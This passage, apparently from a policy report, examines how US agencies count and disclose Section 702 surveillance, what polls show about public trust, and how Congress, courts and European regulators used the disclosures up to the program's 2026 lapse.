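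The public follows the query count to learn how often officials single out Americans in the data, and an official who clicks on an American's name is singling that person out. This is a reason to count such tools, despite the drawback that an agent who clicks through forty names in one target's correspondence would add forty queries to the total.

The dispute has since spread to the other agencies. If the press reports cited by the Brennan Center are right that the FBI, NSA and CIA went on using similar filtering tools, their 2025 totals are incomplete. ODNI published those totals fifteen days after the surveillance court's opinion of March 17, 2026, and its report does not mention these tools. The opinion was still secret at the end of October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking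 the law to hide its misconduct.

Wrong labels are a smaller problem. FBI staff must mark whether each search term concerns an American. In one quarterly report from late 2024, the government listed 2,275 searches for Americans. It had found 56 other searches that staff had wrongly marked as not involving an American, and 261 wrongly marked as involving one, of which 113 were deliberate entries made while testing the system. On balance, these errors make the quarter's total too high, but only by a few percent. The FISC still thought the FBI needed to keep more accurate records.

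Both sides of the warrant debate can cite a low count of FBI searches. The government's supporters say it proves that the 2024 reforms worked. Just Security answers that officials used to say a warrant requirement would overwhelm the courts, and that this argument is much weaker if the FBI makes only a few thousand searches a year.

### Eleven targets and 434 million records

The choice of unit mattered even more in the program that replaced the bulk collection of phone records. In 2018 the program had 11 targets, but phone companies gave the NSA more than 434 million call records, or about 39 million per target.

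The program's two steps explain most of the difference between 11 targets and 434 million records. The NSA received the records of everyone in contact with a target's number and then of everyone in contact with those people. Each call or text message produced one record, or two if the companies at both ends reported it. The records contained about 19 million different phone numbers. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the number of targets would think the program affected almost nobody, and one who saw only the number of records might think it covered the whole country. The number of phone numbers is the best guide to how many people it affected, although some people have several numbers and some numbers belong to businesses.

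The program ended without producing much of value, and ODNI has had no call-record figures to report since 2018. The same problem persists on a smaller scale in its figures for business records, which the FBI obtains with an order from the surveillance court. ODNI illustrates its method with a hypothetical John Doe, who has email accounts with three companies. Each company hands over ten addresses that were in contact with his. ODNI would report one target and 33 identifiers, counting his three addresses and the thirty others. Between 2024 and 2025, the actual number of targets fell from five to three, which on its own would suggest that this kind of surveillance had shrunk, but the number of identifiers rose from 63,260 to 268,369.

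### The missing number

ODNI has never published an estimate of how many Americans' communications the government collects incidentally under Section 702, and the number of targets gives only a loose idea. The government would have collected the communications of about 35,000 Americans if one target in ten had written to one American, but 3.5 million if every target had written to ten different Americans.

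Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall began asking for an estimate in 2011. The NSA's inspector general answered in 2012 that the work would take too many people away from the agency's mission and would itself violate Americans' privacy. In June 2017 Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that a meaningful count remained "infeasible."

The privacy argument against counting Americans who write to targets sounds odd but has some force. The NSA investigates the nationality and location of its targets, not of everyone who writes to them, and an email address seldom shows where its owner lives. To count a woman in Ohio who wrote to a target, the NSA would first have to find out where she lived, and perhaps read a message that no analyst would otherwise have opened.

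The simplest method would be to examine a random sample. Privacy groups have argued that a limited review of this kind would be worth the intrusion if the NSA deleted what it learned about individuals. NSA staff did a similar but narrower review in 2011, when Judge John Bates demanded figures. They went through 50,440 internet transactions by hand, looking for messages sent between people inside the United States, and could not determine whether 224 of them qualified. A sample would therefore probably produce a wide range, but the public would still learn whether the number was in the thousands or the millions.

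The NSA could also count using technical clues, such as a phone number's country code or the apparent location of an internet connection. The Board recommended annual counts of this kind in 2014. Analysts would not have to read messages, but the clues suggest where a device is, not whether its owner is American. The counts would therefore miss an American living in Paris and include a French tourist in New York.

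In 2022 two computer scientists at Princeton, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, proposed a method that answers the objection that counting Americans in the NSA's collected messages means prying into their lives. Email companies often know roughly where their users are, and the NSA knows which accounts appear in the messages it has collected. Under the proposal, both sides would encrypt their lists and run a joint calculation that revealed only a total, such as the number of collected messages involving accounts in the United States. The NSA would learn nothing new about individual users, and the companies would not learn whose messages the NSA held. The calculation would measure location instead of citizenship, and it would work only if the government and the large companies agreed to take part.

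Until the government tries one of these methods, the closest published substitute is data on U.S. persons mentioned in intelligence reports. In 2025 the NSA issued 4,043 reports based at least partly on Section 702 that referred to a U.S. person, and 2,000 of them openly identified at least one. At other agencies' request, it also revealed 24,487 identities that its reports had hidden, almost twice as many as in 2024. A single report about foreign hackers caused that increase. These figures cover only the Americans whom analysts considered worth mentioning, and the NSA cannot readily tell which references came from Section 702 and which from other surveillance.

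### What companies may publish

The companies that receive surveillance orders could provide a separate check, since they keep their own records of the government's requests. After the Snowden leaks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish their numbers. In January 2014 they settled with the Justice Department, which let them publish ranges instead of exact figures.

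The USA FREEDOM Act wrote a version of this arrangement into law. A company can choose how much detail to give, but more detail means wider ranges. If it separates orders for the contents of messages from other orders, it must use ranges of 500 or 1,000, starting at zero. If it combines all national security requests into one annual total, it can use ranges of 100. A company that received three orders for contents and a company that received 900 can both report "0–999."

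Twitter sued in October 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, including zeros for kinds of request it had not received. The government argued that exact figures would show foreign adversaries which services it was watching and which were safe to use. A national total does not reveal this, which explains why ODNI can publish precise totals while each company has to report in bands. It is less clear that the bands need to be so wide. The government defended them in classified declarations, which Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to read.

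A federal district judge ruled for the government in 2020. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in March 2023, after its judges read the classified material. It applied the strictest constitutional test for limits on speech and found that the restriction met that test. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

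## Did public trust recover?

After the leaks, intelligence officials hoped that publishing more would win back the public's trust. Polls give little sign that it did. Approval of the NSA's data collection fell between the summer of 2013 and January 2014. Confidence in the people running the intelligence agencies seems to have risen by 2017, but by 2023 it was lower than just after the leaks. In 2024 fewer than half of Americans thought the agencies respected their privacy. But much else happened in those years, so the polls can't isolate the effect of publishing more.

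People use "trust" for at least three attitudes that pollsters measure separately: approval of a surveillance program, confidence in the agency that runs it, and belief that somebody keeps the agency within the law. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. In August 2013 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 1,008 adults by telephone. *Balancing act* (Tompson, Agiesta and Benz, 2013) reports that 73 percent had at least some confidence in the intelligence agencies, but only 12 percent favored leaving the control of surveillance to a secret court where no lawyer argued against the government.

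### Approval of the programs

In a poll of 1,004 adults on June 6–9, 2013, within days of the first story, 56 percent called the phone-records program an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 41 percent called it unacceptable, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013). The following week, Pew Research Center (2013) asked whether people approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts," and 48 percent approved while 47 percent disapproved. Opinion may not have changed between the two polls, because the second question also covered internet data and asked about approval instead of acceptance.

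Pew repeated the second question, so those answers can be compared. In July about half approved and 44 percent disapproved, according to Common Dreams (2014), a progressive news site. By mid-January 2014, in a sample of 1,504, 40 percent approved and 53 percent disapproved. Pew Research Center (2014) reported that approval among Democrats had dropped from 58 percent in June to 46 percent. The Board published its report on the program four days after this poll ended, so the report cannot have caused the decline. Seven months of leaks and the documents the government released in response are a more likely cause.

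In a longer series of four polls, AP-NORC asked whether people favored or opposed two kinds of warrantless surveillance: listening to "any telephone calls" made abroad, and reading "any emails sent in the United States." The figures below, from AP-NORC (2023), are the percentages who favored each kind, took neither side, or opposed it.

| Poll | Sample | Calls made abroad: favor / neither / oppose | Emails within the US: favor / neither / oppose |
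|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2011 | 1,087 | 49 / 17 / 34 | 30 / 13 / 55 |
| August 2013 | 1,008 | 49 / 14 / 36 | 27 / 10 / 62 |
| August 2021 | 1,729 | 28 / 27 / 44 | 17 / 21 / 62 |
| March 2023 | 1,081 | 28 / 28 / 44 | 16 / 22 / 62 |

Support for listening to foreign calls fell by 21 points between 2013 and 2021, but part of that drop may be due to a change in polling method. AP-NORC conducted the first two polls by telephone and the later ones mostly online, and the share who took neither side roughly doubled. People may find it easier to tick "neither" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer. Opposition to reading Americans' emails did not change after 2013. The safest conclusion is that fewer people actively supported warrantless surveillance in 2021 than in 2013, by an uncertain amount.

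The questions are also a poor guide to what people thought of Section 702. AP-NORC's 2023 poll asked about "any" foreign calls, and did not mention that the agencies had to choose foreign targets or that a court approved the rules. Some people who opposed the practice as worded might have accepted the actual program. An Associated Press story carried by PBS nonetheless described the practices in the poll as ones that Section 702 authorized.

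Fear of terrorism probably affects these answers too. In August 2013 Americans were split, 46 to 45 percent, on warrantless analysis of internet activities and communications. The Daily Universe, a student newspaper, reported a later AP-NORC poll in which 56 percent favored such surveillance and 28 percent opposed it. That poll was apparently from December 2015, just after the mass shooting in San Bernardino. By 2021 fewer than three in ten found it acceptable, according to AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021). The questions were not worded identically, but the swings are large, and official publications continued throughout.

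### Confidence in the agencies

AP-NORC also asks whether people have a great deal of confidence, only some or hardly any in those running various institutions. The list includes the military, which offers a rough comparison.

| Poll | Sample | Great deal of confidence in intelligence agencies | Hardly any confidence in intelligence agencies | Great deal of confidence in the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
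| August 2013 | 1,008 | 24% | 26% | 56% |
| June 2017 | 1,068 | 29% | 17% | 56% |
| February 2020 | 1,074 | 27% | 18% | 54% |
| September 2020 | 1,108 | 23% | 19% | 53% |
| February 2022 | 1,289 | 23% | 24% | 42% |
| April 2022 | 1,085 | 25% | 26% | 47% |
| March 2023 | 1,081 | 18% | 31% | 37% |

The change between 2013 and 2017 is the best evidence that trust recovered. The share with hardly any confidence fell by nine points, more than sampling error would normally produce, while the Board, the surveillance court and ODNI were establishing their new publications. Confidence in the military stayed level, so people had not become more positive about everything. But the survey also switched from telephone to online interviews between those years. The agencies had also publicly accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 election, which may have improved their standing with some voters. And the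 series begins after the leaks, so it does not show how much confidence people had before them.

The gain did not last. By March 2023 the share with a great deal of confidence had fallen to 18 percent, 11 points lower than in 2017. Over the same period, confidence in the military fell by 19 points and confidence in the Supreme Court by 10, so it would be a mistake to blame the surveillance record for the 11-point drop.

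More recent polls used different questions. In February 2026, YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) asked 1,063 adult citizens how trustworthy they found various agencies. The NSA was rated trustworthy by 29 percent and untrustworthy by 29 percent, while the CIA was rated trustworthy by 26 percent and untrustworthy by 36 percent. Later that month, The Economist/YouGov (2026) offered 1,551 people four levels of confidence, and 37 percent said they had very little in the CIA. This result does not show that confidence had fallen again since AP-NORC's 31 percent, because AP-NORC used a three-point scale and people spread their answers differently over four points.

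### Belief that oversight works

Pollsters have rarely asked directly whether people think oversight of surveillance works. Tompson and colleagues came closest in 2013. In their poll, 12 percent favored the surveillance court's process, 59 percent opposed it, and 68 percent wanted a lawyer to argue against the government there. They told respondents that the proceedings were classified and one-sided, which was true but may have prompted some of the opposition. In 2015, Congress provided for outside advisers to the court. AP-NORC's 2023 poll had no comparable question, so we can't tell whether the advisers reassured anyone.

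The closest thing to a regular measure comes from the University of Texas, which has polled about 1,000 adults every year since 2017 and publishes the results with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. It asks how effective the intelligence agencies are at "respecting the privacy and civil liberties of Americans." The table gives the percentage who answered "very" or "somewhat" effective.

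| Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43% | 51% | 42% |
| July–August 2018 | 51% | 56% | 54% |
| May 2022 | 44% | 59% | 34% |
| July 2024 | 48% | 65% | 41% |

The overall figure stayed close to half from 2018 to 2022. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021) gives the 2020 figure as 51 percent in one place and 52 in another. The 2024 figure is five points higher than the 2017 figure, which is about the largest difference that chance alone could produce between two samples of this size. The same people think highly of the agencies' competence, and in 2024, 83 percent considered them effective at preventing terrorist attacks.

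The university also asks who should be "principally responsible" for making sure the agencies stay within the law. In 2024, 28 percent chose the National Security Council (the president's advisory body), 22 percent Congress, 21 percent the agencies' directors and 13 percent the courts. The researchers take the scattered answers as a sign that the public does not understand oversight. That may be true, but the question was who *should* have the job, so a well-informed person could reasonably pick any of these. The published surveys do not list the Board as an answer.

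### What people knew about the new publications

President Obama's speech of January 17, 2014, which announced limits on the phone-records program, got far more publicity than a redacted court opinion normally does. But Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) found that half of the public had heard nothing about the changes and another 41 percent had heard only a little. Among those who had heard something, 73 percent thought the changes would not increase privacy protections and 21 percent thought they would, the Washington Examiner reported. Pew stopped interviewing two days after the speech, so some people may have learned more later.

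Awareness of the affair was low ten years later. In a March 2023 AP-NORC poll, 30 percent of adults supported what Snowden had done and 23 percent opposed it, but 46 percent had no opinion, even though the question briefly described it. In the Texas poll of 2024, 18 percent named official websites, testimony and public statements as their main source of news about intelligence. Even in that group, many have probably never opened a Board report. Most people who learn anything from the publications presumably learn it from journalists, who tend to report the violations.

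Polls are mixed on whether better-informed people view surveillance more favorably. Morning Consult's *What U.S. Voters Think of Renewing a Key Government Surveillance Tool* (2023) surveyed 3,964 registered voters in October 2023 and found that those who had heard "a lot" or "some" about Section 702 were more likely to want it renewed. In the Texas poll of May 2022, 25 percent of people who could correctly name several foreign leaders called the agencies a threat to civil liberties, compared with 13 percent of others. They were also more likely to call the agencies vital to national security, by 62 to 53 percent. Each person could choose only one of these descriptions, so both figures were higher mainly because fewer knowledgeable people had no opinion.

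Neither comparison shows how reading a court opinion or a Board report affects a person's views. People who had heard of Section 702 may already have followed national security and supported the agencies for other reasons. Being able to name the president of France is a poor measure of how much someone knows about surveillance.

### Slick and Busby's polls

The Texas surveys began as a test of whether openness builds trust. Stephen Slick, a former CIA operations officer who directs the university's Intelligence Studies Project, and Joshua Busby, a professor of public affairs, wanted to examine the Transparency Initiative that James Clapper started after the leaks. In their account, the initiative assumed that people who understood the agencies better would be more inclined to see them as legitimate, and that the resulting trust would make up for the drawbacks of doing intelligence work more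 openly. *Glasnost for US Intelligence* (Busby and Slick, 2018) explains that the agencies could hardly conduct their own polls of Americans, because that would revive uncomfortable memories of the Cold War.

Between 2017 and 2018 the agencies' privacy rating rose by eight points. Slick, Busby and Burns (2019), in *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, did not credit openness for the rise, partly because they had not asked people why they held their views. Their figures support this caution. Ratings rose on all six tasks in the survey, including a 12-point rise, from 58 to 70 percent, for protecting defense secrets from foreign governments. Greater openness would not obviously convince people that an agency is better at keeping secrets, so a general improvement in the agencies' image seems a more likely explanation.

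The next year's results fit the theory even less well. By 2019 intelligence leaders were avoiding public appearances because they did not want to contradict President Trump, yet about two-thirds of Americans called the agencies vital, the highest share so far. Slick and Busby (2020) concluded in *Support for U.S. Intelligence Continues, Despite Presidential Attacks and Concerns Over Transparency* that the agencies' lower profile had not hurt their support. This is a weak test of whether legally required documents affect support, because ODNI kept publishing its annual statistics throughout, and the decline was mostly in officials' willingness to speak in public.

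After six polls, Slick, Busby and Nguyen saw "no reflection in the survey results" that efforts at transparency were having an impact (*2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*). Two polls later, the same researchers wrote in *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* that these efforts had not overcome widespread concern about privacy. Yet the public has consistently wanted more openness. In 2024, 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, thought the agencies could share more information without becoming less effective.

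### Experiments on openness

Unlike these polls, an experiment can show information to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch researcher in public administration, has run several with ordinary government bodies. In one, published in 2010, participants visited a local council's website, which offered them full minutes of its meetings, restricted minutes or none. Those who saw more information rated the council as less competent. Those who saw only the restricted minutes thought it less honest than people who saw none did.

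In 2013 he and colleagues published matching sets of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Openness had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was stronger in South Korea. One explanation is that people imagine government is more orderly than it is, and think less of it when they see how officials make decisions.

The result about restricted minutes is the most relevant to surveillance, because every published court opinion on Section 702 has parts blacked out, and readers may reasonably wonder what those parts say. But council minutes are very different from secret intelligence. People can see for themselves what their council does, and they have little reason to think it is hiding anything dangerous. A partial disclosure that would disappoint a trusting resident of a Dutch town might reassure someone who already suspects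 an intelligence agency of the worst.

In April 2023 the FBI arrested a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard over a leak of classified military documents. Polls from before and after the arrest allow a rough test of whether such events change public confidence in the intelligence agencies. AP-NORC had asked about that confidence in March, and asked again in May. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) reports no significant change. Since a leak that dominated the news for days did not measurably change confidence, a redacted opinion on a government website probably would not either.

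### Why the polls cannot settle the cause

The new publications were available to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group of Americans who went without them. The leaks, the government's releases and the first reforms also overlapped. Someone who trusted the NSA less in January 2014 might have been reacting to what the agency had done, to Snowden's exposure of it, or to something the government itself had published.

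Party loyalty has a large effect on views of surveillance, and did so before Donald Trump. In 2006, under George W. Bush, 37 percent of Democrats found NSA surveillance acceptable. In June 2013, under Obama, 64 percent did, according to The World's *Majority of US citizens in favor of NSA phone tracking* (2013). After 2016 the parties' positions shifted again. By 2021, 74 percent of Republicans opposed warrantless monitoring of domestic phone calls, compared with 62 percent of Democrats.

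The clearest case of partisan change is a question about whether the agencies help the president develop sound foreign policies. In 2020, with Trump in office, 79 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats thought they did. In 2024, with Biden in office, 54 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats did. Almost nobody outside government can see how well the agencies advise a president, so people were presumably rating the president. An overall figure can stay level while millions of people change their minds in opposite directions.

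The errors in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page may also have affected Republicans' trust. Slick and colleagues think Republicans' doubts about privacy are probably linked to Trump's claim that the government had spied on his campaign for political reasons. The Justice Department's inspector general published his findings about the applications in December 2019. The share of Republicans who called the intelligence agencies vital was 74 percent in summer 2019 and 71 percent in summer 2020. It fell to 58 percent in the 2021 poll, after Biden had taken office. The much larger drop therefore coincided with the change of president, though some Republicans may have given the inspector general's findings more weight once their own party was out of power.

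Trust in government has also been falling in areas unrelated to surveillance. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), based on a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026, found that the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment had fallen from 25 to 15 percent in two years. Fortune (2026) reported that mistrust was also higher than at the end of Trump's first term, particularly among Democrats. If only 15 percent trust unemployment figures, which most people can compare with some experience of their own, ODNI can't expect its count of secret searches to reassure many. Trust also differs by party. Semafor's *Many Americans lack confidence in US govt to foil terror attacks* (2026) cited a 2026 Gallup poll in which 36 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans had no confidence at all in the government's ability to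 protect them from terrorism.

These data show only that a decade of publications did not produce a large, lasting rise in trust. The publications may have raised trust slightly or slowed its decline. They may instead have lowered it slightly by giving journalists a steady supply of official admissions of wrongdoing.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust, the goal assumed so far, is the wrong goal, notably in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Trusting a dishonest or incompetent institution harms people, so they should want to trust only institutions that are trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable, whatever the public thinks of them. O'Neill also doubted that openness by itself helps much, because it reduces secrecy but not necessarily deception. People need evidence they can check, since a mass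 of information they cannot assess leaves them no better able to decide whom to believe.

By her standard, the fall in approval after June 2013 looks less like a failure. That month, 53 percent of Americans told Pew that the government's data collection had helped to prevent terrorist attacks. The Board later found no case in which the phone records, one part of that collection, had foiled an attack. Many people had believed a claim that the files did not support, so their trust was misplaced. As approval fell over the next seven months, public opinion moved closer to the evidence, most of which had not yet come out.

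The later polls are less reassuring. The agencies' privacy rating was among the highest in the Texas series in July 2020, during the period when the FBI was making most of the 278,000 improper searches that the surveillance court described in April 2022. People could not have known about these searches, because the court's opinion remained secret until May 2023. Publishing it gave readers a good reason to trust the FBI less, so a resulting fall in trust would have been a sign that transparency was working.

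Applying O'Neill's standard also requires more specific questions than pollsters usually ask. A reader of the court's March 2025 opinion might reasonably have concluded that FBI agents were following the rules for recorded searches much better than before, but that the FBI could not be relied on to know which searches it was making. None of these polls let people express both views.

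## Did the disclosures convince Congress, courts and European regulators?

Few Americans read the Board's reports or the surveillance court's opinions. Members of Congress, judges and European officials had more reason to, because they had to make decisions about Section 702. They mostly accepted the facts in these documents, but both sides of an argument often used the same facts.

### The renewals of 2018 and 2024

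In December 2012, six months before the first Snowden story, the Senate voted to renew Section 702 for five years. It rejected, by 54 votes to 37, Senator Jeff Merkley's proposal that the government disclose the surveillance court's important rulings. When the law next came up for renewal, in the winter of 2017–18, both sides could quote such rulings.

Officials who wanted a renewal cited the Board's 2014 judgment that the program was valuable and that nobody had deliberately abused it. Opponents cited Judge Collyer's 2017 opinion on the NSA's prohibited searches and the government's refusal to estimate how many Americans' messages it held. In his speech *FISA*, Senate majority leader McConnell (2018) stressed that the law did not allow the targeting of American citizens. In *The Blank Check of Section 702*, Tulsi Gabbard (2018), then a Democratic congresswoman from Hawaii, objected that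 the government could "collect, retain, and search" Americans' communications without a warrant. Both statements were accurate, because the program collected Americans' communications incidentally while targeting foreigners.

On January 11, 2018, the House voted 233 to 183 to reject a substitute bill that would have required a warrant for such searches, then passed the renewal by 256 to 164, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom (2018). The renewal bill's table of contents, printed in the Congressional Record (2018), includes sections on rules for queries, publication of the agencies' privacy procedures, extra reporting and improvements to the Board. Congress mostly responded to the disclosures by asking for more disclosure, apart from a narrow court-order rule for criminal investigations, which the FBI then failed to follow.

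By 2024 opponents had stronger evidence. The surveillance court had described 278,000 improper FBI searches, a figure that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, cited repeatedly. The Board's majority had also recommended court approval. Supporters cited the same documents, in which every member of the Board had found the program valuable and the court had noted that the FBI was improving. On April 12 the House voted 212 to 212 on an amendment requiring a warrant. The tie defeated the amendment, but support for a warrant requirement had grown by 29 votes since 2018.

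The comparison is rough, because the 2018 substitute contained many other changes and the House had new members. The disclosure that angered Republicans most also concerned a different part of the law. Two days before the vote, Donald Trump urged them to "KILL FISA", saying the government had used it to spy on his campaign. The FBI had monitored Carter Page with individual court orders under FISA's ordinary procedures, not under Section 702.

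Congress renewed the law for only two years, partly to win over Republicans who hoped that Trump would be president when it next expired. Gabbard dropped her opposition in January 2025 and credited the reforms passed since she had left Congress. But she also had another reason to change her mind, because she needed the votes of senators who supported the law to be confirmed as Director of National Intelligence.

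### Five votes in the spring of 2026

Trump, president again, now wanted the law renewed. The White House asked for an 18-month extension without changes, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The law was due to expire on April 20.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Extend to April 30 | Passed both chambers |
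| April 29 | Renew for three years | Passed the House, 235–191; stalled in the Senate |
| April 30 | Extend to June 12 | Passed the Senate by voice vote and the House, 261–111 |
| June 5 | Take up a further renewal | Failed in the Senate, 47–52 |
| June 11 | Extend to July 2 | Failed in the House, 198–218 |

Some 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in the House to block a longer renewal, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026). Shortly after 2 a.m., the House instead passed the first extension, for ten days.

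The three-year bill that the House passed on April 29 included stiffer criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to explain its searches for Americans in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). It also included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which some House Republicans had wanted. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, would not support a bill with the ban, and the Senate passed another short extension instead. Ron Wyden allowed it to pass after the intelligence committee's leaders agreed to press for the release of the surveillance court's secret March opinion, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

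In May Gabbard announced she was stepping down. Trump chose Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to run ODNI temporarily. Pulte had no known national security experience and had used the housing post to promote mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump saw as enemies, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Democrats refused to extend the law unless Trump withdrew Pulte's appointment. On June 11 Trump nominated federal prosecutor Jay Clayton as permanent director, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while." The House voted down the last extension that day, and Section 702 expired on June 12.

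### What the repeal changed

Section 702 and the rest of Title VII of FISA were repealed on a date set by the 2008 law that created Section 702. Surveillance continued because a transition clause keeps existing court orders and the government's directives to companies in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a new certification in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

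Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service explains why companies would have a weak legal case for refusing. They keep their legal immunity for complying with a directive. They can challenge one before the surveillance court, but the court can order them to obey and hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008 the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under an expired surveillance law because that law had a similar transition clause. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk," but that accepting any risk was irresponsible when Congress could reduce it to zero.

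The repeal will matter much more if Congress has still not acted by March 17. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, as it does for ordinary FISA surveillance. In 2025 it had about 577 times as many targets under Section 702 as under powers that require probable cause. The court could not process that many applications, and many of the targets, such as a foreign journalist with useful sources, would not qualify because they are not agents of a foreign power.

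Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley instead urged the administration, in a letter of June 6, to identify the targets it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. The laws requiring ODNI to publish court opinions and statistics are in another part of FISA and survived the repeal. But a program run on the president's authority alone would not need a yearly ruling from the surveillance court, so there would be no ruling to publish.

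### Compliance failures, Pulte and the voting bill

Pulte's appointment best explains the timing of the lapse. Republican leaders had been close to a bipartisan coalition for a longer renewal before Trump announced the appointment, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026). McDaniel was more cautious, reporting progress toward a three-year deal with moderate reforms but calling it far from certain. The June 11 vote supports this explanation. The bill got 198 votes under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds, or 278 of the 416 cast. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026). If all 19 Republicans had voted for the bill, it would still have been 61 votes short.

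But Congress faced a June deadline only because it had failed to agree in April, before Pulte became an issue. Lawmakers of both parties had spent months arguing over a warrant requirement, and the published record of improper searches was their main reason for wanting one. That record also made the objection to Pulte more persuasive. Democratic leaders said they feared a director with a "demonstrated willingness" to search government databases for dirt on Trump's opponents, and the surveillance court had already described improper FBI searches of this database for political donors, protesters and a US senator.

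Trump's demand that Congress also pass the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voting rules, cannot have caused Section 702 to lapse. *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* (Viviani, 2026) described the demand as a new obstacle three days after the law had expired. *A Closed-Door GOP Battle Erupts Over Trump’s Plan* (McKinnon, 2026) reported that week that Senate Republicans refused to combine the voting bill with the renewal. The voting bill lacked even a simple majority in the Senate, so the demand may have helped keep Section 702 from being revived over the summer.

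Replacing Pulte did not end the impasse either. In July Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, and two other Democratic senators said they would not back a renewal under Clayton (Silverio, 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*). Congress was reluctant to renew the law for long in large part because of the compliance record, but it refused even a three-week extension because of Pulte's appointment.

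### The attempt to renew after the election

In November the Democrats won both chambers, and supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that "a very different 702" would emerge in early 2027 if they waited (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). His warning is good evidence that an unchanged law would soon lack the votes to pass, because he wanted to keep it.

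Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had extended the law for four months this way in December 2023. Wyden told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close, and opposed a renewal without it. The heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA wrote to Congress supporting renewal. At the beginning of December, Congress had not restored the law, and the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, still described its inclusion in the defense bill as undecided.

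### What American judges could use

In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by Amnesty International and others, because they could not show that the government was collecting their messages or was about to. The later disclosures made it easier for plaintiffs to argue that their messages were being collected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the Board's description of upstream collection to argue that the NSA must be copying some of its traffic, and a federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2017. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege to keep the decisive evidence, which was still classified, out of court. In 2021 the same court upheld the dismissal of the case.

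Some criminal defendants got further in challenging the surveillance. The government had assured the Supreme Court in the Amnesty case that it would notify defendants when it used Section 702 evidence against them, but it began doing so only in late 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, was notified in 2014. In 2019 an appeals court considering his case relied on the Board's 2014 report to explain how the program worked. The case later led to the 2025 ruling that searching the collected data for an American generally requires a warrant.

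### European courts and the Board

European Union law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections are not "essentially equivalent" to its own, so thousands of companies depended on Privacy Shield, an arrangement the European Commission approved in 2016. The Commission's decision cited the Board's 2014 report to support the point that Section 702 involved choosing specific targets rather than collecting everything in bulk.

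Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained in 2013 about Facebook sending data from Ireland to the United States. In July 2020, in the judgment known as Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield. It had two main objections:

- American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary. The Commission's own decision acknowledged that the surveillance court approved programs without checking whether individuals were properly targeted.
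- Europeans had no independent court or similar body that could hear their complaints and bind the intelligence agencies.

The judges could accept everything the Board had written about targeting and still reach this result, because an accurate report does not give a woman in Vienna a judge who can order the NSA to delete her messages. In a paper that September, the US government replied that the judgment rested on the Commission's findings from 2016, and it cited newer public documents as evidence that the surveillance court did supervise targeting. This was a fair point about the first objection but did little to answer the second.

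The Commission also had some influence over the Board. In 2017 it asked the US government to fill the Board's empty seats and publish the Board's report on Obama's 2014 privacy directive, which gave foreigners some protections. In October 2018, around the time of the next joint review of Privacy Shield, new members took office and the Board released the report. The US government had a reason to act on the Commission's requests because the Commission could suspend Privacy Shield, which American companies needed.

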